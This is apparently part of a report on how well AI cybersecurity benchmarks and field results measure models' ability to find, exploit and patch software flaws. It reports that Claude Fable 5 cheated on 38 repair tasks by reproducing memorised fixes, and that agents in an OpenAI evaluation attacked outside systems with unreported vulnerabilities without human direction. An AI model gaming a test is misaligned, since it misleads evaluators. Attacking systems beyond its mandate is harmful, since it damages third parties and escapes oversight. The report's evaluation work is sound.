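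Two models that attempted the same items can differ clearly even if their ranges overlap. Suppose Model A solves 22 of 41 items and Model B solves 12, giving ranges of 39% to 68% and 18% to 44%. If they solved ten items in common, A solved 12 that B missed and B solved two that A missed. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time, so A is probably better.

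### Why more items don't cure wrong labels

A larger sample reduces chance error but not errors that affect every part of the sample equally. Suppose a model classifies 90% of functions correctly, and a random 20% of a benchmark's labels are wrong. The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its expected score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%.

| Items | Expected score | Margin of error |
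|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 8.6 points |
| 1,000 | 74% | 2.7 points |
| 10,000 | 74% | 0.9 points |

The result is still 16 points too low with 10,000 items, even though it looks very precise. Checking the labels of a few hundred items would be more useful than collecting thousands more of the same quality.

### One attempt or several

Some benchmarks report how often a model succeeds in one attempt, and others how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. If a model has a 40% chance on every item and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in four is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. But if it always solves 40% of the items and never solves the rest, its score stays at 40% however many attempts it gets. So readers can't convert a score based on several attempts into a single-attempt score without results for each item.

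In CWE-bench, the best agent solved 198 of the 250 tasks (79%) within four attempts. The three leading agents solved 226 between them, but some of that gain comes from having more attempts in total. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues instead averaged over repeated runs, which reduces the effect of luck in each run but adds no new test items. Three runs on 18 programs are therefore much less informative than single runs on 54.

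Which score is more useful depends on how much work it takes to check each attempt. If a program can test each PoC automatically, failed attempts use only computing time, and the best-of-several score is a fair guide to what a user would get. A developer who has to read every proposed patch would learn more from the single-attempt score.

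## Agreement between tests and results on real software

A benchmark score is useful mainly for predicting how a model would do on other tasks. If several tests of one ability rank models in the same order, the ranking probably doesn't depend on the quirks of a single test. But only results on ordinary software can show whether the ability carries over to it.

### One index from about fifteen tests

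Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines scores from about fifteen security benchmarks into one index, the Cyber-ECI. The benchmarks, most of which require working exploits or simulated attacks, include ExploitBench, ExploitGym, CyberGym and Cybench. The analysis appeared in June, after critics argued that Anthropic was exaggerating the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview.

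The index adapts Epoch AI's general method for combining benchmarks. That method gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then looks for the values that best fit all the known scores:

```text
expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))
```

Models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. The formula also shows why an easy test can't separate strong models. Suppose the slope is 1 and Model A is one unit more able than Model B. On a benchmark whose difficulty equals B's ability, B scores 50% and A scores 73%. On a benchmark four units easier, B scores 98.2% and A scores 99.3%. That gap is less than half a task on a test with 40 tasks, like Cybench.

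This is partly why Mythos Preview at first looked no better than GPT-5.5. Many of the early comparisons used tests that both models had nearly saturated. Some also used an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym later showed a large gap. On the combined index, the version Anthropic released to partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted both models among the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen.

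Epoch AI rescaled two of the benchmarks because a perfect score was unattainable. ExploitGym's makers privately estimated that 60–70% of its flaws let an attacker run code, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. This raises Mythos Preview's score, 157 successes out of 898, from 17% to 27%. For CyberGym, Epoch AI set the maximum at 95% because about 5% of the descriptions were too vague. It suspected that this correction was too small.

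The index mixes single-attempt scores with scores from the best of 8, 12 or 16 attempts, and Epoch AI had to read some figures off published graphs. Only one of the benchmarks concerns defence and none tests repair, so a high index mostly means that a model is good at attacking software.

Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. The nearest was Anthropic's private OSS-Fuzz test, on which Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of trials and Claude Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. Epoch AI therefore looked at vulnerability records from 21 large organisations. Their reports of high- and critical-severity flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, just as Anthropic's partners started using Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for the work, and a bigger search with an older model might have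 found many of the same flaws.

Two other findings suggest that older models were already good at finding flaws. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, although recognizing a flaw can be much easier than finding it in a large project. In curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in developing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

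Skill at finding bugs and skill at exploiting them also differed in Claude Opus 5, which was close to Mythos 5 at causing crashes but well behind at exploiting them. Anthropic had avoided training it directly on offensive tasks, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*. An index built mostly from exploitation tests is therefore a poor substitute for a test of bug-finding.

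### Claude Fable 5 on secure repair

A model can do very well on attack benchmarks and poorly on repair. Claude Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, with the same underlying model and added safeguards. *Claude Fable 5* (Compagna, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Endor Labs gave the model 200 repair tasks based on past vulnerabilities. The model worked inside the coding agent Claude Code and had 40 minutes for each task. Its changes passed the functional tests in 59.8% of cases and the security tests in only 19.0%. If all the secure changes also worked, about a third of the working changes were secure.

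Endor Labs ran this test itself and sells security tools, so it benefits if coding agents look unsafe. But the result is consistent with Mythos 5's high score on CyberGym, which tests only whether a model can trigger known flaws. Endor Labs asked for code that works and resists attack, and in some tasks the model had to rebuild parts the testers had removed. One task, from a library for encrypted messages, needed a limit on the size of compressed data. A model could be excellent at triggering memory errors and still omit that limit.

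The set-up explains some of the failures. Fifteen runs reached the time limit, and two of those passed the security tests. If the other 13 had passed, the security score would have risen by only about seven points.

Endor Labs also confirmed cheating on 38 tasks, the most it had recorded since it tightened its instructions. In 33 of these, the model had reproduced a fix from its training data. One patch matched 34 lines of the original fix exactly, including the comments, and another cited a CVE number that appeared nowhere in the task. Endor Labs says its "fair" scores exclude such cases, but it isn't clear whether they count as failures or are removed from the total. If they count as failures, removing them from the total would raise the security score to roughly 23%.

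### One system on planted, past and new flaws

Microsoft has tested a single system on several kinds of code. The system, code-named MDASH, uses more than 100 specialized agents and several language models. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) gives these results:

| Code | Result |
|---|---|
| Private sample driver with 21 planted flaws | All 21 found, with no false alarms in one run |
| Windows logging component, 28 past flaws | 96% found |
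| Windows networking component, 7 past flaws | All found |
| CyberGym, Level 1 | 88.45% |
| Current Windows networking and authentication code | 16 new vulnerabilities, four of them critical |

The system did well on all of them, which is encouraging, but results from one system can't show that a higher benchmark score leads to more discoveries. Showing that would require comparing several systems with different scores on the same software, with the same budget.

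The test on past flaws also has problems. Microsoft designed the agents by studying past CVEs and their patches, possibly including some in the test. It also wrote an add-on for the logging component and partly credits it for the 96%. Microsoft warns that this figure doesn't predict how many of the component's future flaws the system will find.

In June, Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) reported a score of 96.5% on CyberGym. This score counts any crash, even one caused by a flaw other than the intended one, so it isn't comparable with the 83.1% for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI notes that leading models already score above 95% when any crash counts.

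In 34 of the 52 CyberGym tasks it failed, the system couldn't produce a working proof of concept. In ten it found the right flaw but dismissed it as a false alarm, and in eight it never found the flaw. Microsoft says that producing the proof is also the main obstacle on real software. This is some evidence that the benchmark captures a real difficulty, although its task descriptions make flaws easier to find than they would be in practice.

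### Rating systems by their work on real software

Lbath and colleagues, who work at NIST, Université Grenoble Alpes and the University of Maryland, approached the problem from the other side. Their November 2026 review rates systems mainly by what they have done on real software. Its autonomy scale, modelled on the levels of driving automation, depends on how much of the work is left to a person:

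| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing |
| A1 | Advise a person who does all the work |
| A2 | Carry out steps that a person specifies |
| A3 | Plan and run the whole task, with help setting up or when it gets stuck |
| A4 | Complete the task on a given target without help |
| A5 | Choose its own targets and work on many of them over long periods |

A second scale rates correctness by the share of delivered results that are right. At C0 most are wrong, and the autonomy level doesn't count. At C1 most are right, and at C2 they are right as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time if nobody has published an expert rate. At C3 the results are expert-level on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years.

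Results on planted flaws, such as those in the AI Cyber Challenge, count only as benchmark evidence, even when the host program is real. So do results on CyberGym's flaws, which are genuine but already known. Somebody has prepared the target in both cases, and the score does not show how much a person would still have to contribute elsewhere. Lbath and colleagues therefore use these results only as supporting evidence and mark them separately.

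These are the dates when any system first reached A4, and some of the evidence:

| Task | Mostly right (C1) | Expert rate (C2) | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering flaws | June 2025 | August 2025 | Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 assessed findings from Mythos Preview |
| Validating flaws | June 2025 | August 2025 | A system for Android apps confirmed 97% of the new flaws it had reported |
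| Patching | October 2025 | September 2026 | OpenAI's Defense Factory had to roll back 0.53% of its fixes |
| Checking patches | October 2025 | September 2026 | Mostly developers' own reports |

Mythos Preview reached C3 for discovery and validation in May 2026. During an OpenAI evaluation two months later, agents used previously unreported vulnerabilities to attack outside systems without human direction. Lbath and colleagues rate this as A5, at C1, for discovery and validation.

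For these ratings, language models screened 53,057 sources and drafted most of the scores. When two of the researchers scored the 16 most recent combinations of task and access level, their autonomy levels matched the models' in only ten. They then clarified the rules, had the models rescore everything, and agreed with the highest level in 15 of 16. But this time they could already see the ratings, which makes agreement more likely. The broad pattern is probably more reliable than any single date.

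### Why patching is the least measured

Running a program can prove that a flaw exists but not that a patch is correct, so a maintainer or another expert usually has to judge the patch. Developers often report how many patches they have delivered, but Lbath and colleagues found few reports of how many proved correct. They suggest that this lack of data partly explains why systems reached the expert rating for patching a year later than for finding flaws. Systems that followed human instructions step by step had already produced expert-quality patches by mid-2025.

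Some measures are also indirect. A rollback rate of 0.53% is low, but people roll back a fix only when they notice a problem. A patch that stops one attack but leaves another way in might stay in place for years. Reviewers in the AI Cyber Challenge study rejected over a third of the patches that had passed every automatic check, so unnoticed faults are a serious possibility.

### What field evidence leaves out

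Lbath and colleagues grade systems by precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, because nobody can count the flaws that a system misses in ordinary software. This can reward caution. A system that reports ten flaws, nine of them real, qualifies as expert, while one that reports 200, 140 of them real, gets only C1 despite finding over 15 times as many real flaws.

The number of flaws found depends heavily on spending. If a model finds one flaw for every $2,000 spent, it finds ten with a budget of $20,000 and a hundred with $200,000, unless the flaws start to run out. If the larger budget came with a new model that was no better, the tenfold rise would look like a large gain in ability. Epoch AI reports that the 21 organisations published about 2,500 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in July 2026, five times the monthly record before Mythos Preview, but adds that greater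 interest in looking for bugs may explain part of the rise.

The records are also noisy. According to Epoch AI (2026), Linux began issuing its own CVEs in February 2024 and then assigned them to thousands of bug fixes copied into older versions, which raised the totals without any new method of discovery. Few records name the tool that found the vulnerability. Lbath and colleagues found that only 2.4–2.8% of records in each quarter of 2026 credited an AI system, but the true share found with AI could be much higher.

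Much of the best field evidence comes from companies describing their own products, and they have little reason to publicize failures. The June 2025 date for unattended discovery depends on one such report, from the security company XBOW. Its staff had reviewed the findings before submitting them. Without that report, the date would be August. Anthropic's partners may be more neutral, but they received free access to the model.

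People also choose the targets, and that choice can greatly change the result. Independent firms confirmed over 90% of the assessed findings from Mythos Preview, but only one of its five findings in curl was a real vulnerability. Five findings are too few to give a reliable rate, but we should expect lower precision in code where earlier tools have already found most of the flaws. Microsoft's engineers, by contrast, aim MDASH at parts of Windows that are hard to check by hand, where more flaws are likely to remain.

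### Points of agreement and disagreement

Benchmarks and field results both show very fast progress since 2024, and they roughly agree on how quickly open-weight models, which anyone can download, catch up with closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the two groups using Epoch AI's index. Lbath and colleagues estimate a delay of about eight months from twelve benchmarks. On real software, they found that open-weight models matched the first closed systems after about 10 months at C1 and 14 months at C2, for both discovery and validation. Longer delays are expected there, because a model is counted only after somebody has used it on real software and published the results.

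Benchmarks and results on real software disagree about repair. In CyberGym-E2E, agents were good at writing patches but struggled to find flaws, while on real software unattended discovery came before unattended repair. The standards differ, since a maintainer may reject a patch that passes a benchmark's tests. The low scores reported by Endor Labs suggest that repair is also hard in a benchmark when the model has to write secure code without a crash to guide it.

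False alarms are more common in the benchmarks than in the field results. GPT-5.2 flagged both the vulnerable and the repaired function in 82% of pairs, while more than 90% of the best agents' reports are correct. The main reason is probably that an agent can run the program and drop any suspicion it can't confirm, but a model that sees one function has to guess. Function-level scores are therefore a poor guide to how many false reports a maintainer would get from a modern agent.

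Test scores and real-world results differ most on attacks. Scores on exploit benchmarks rose sharply in 2026, and Mythos Preview has turned public browser patches into exploits within hours. But among vulnerabilities that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of publication, the median delay has been two to five days every year since 2022. Lbath and colleagues can't tell whether defenders are keeping up, attackers aren't yet using these systems widely, or the records miss such attacks.
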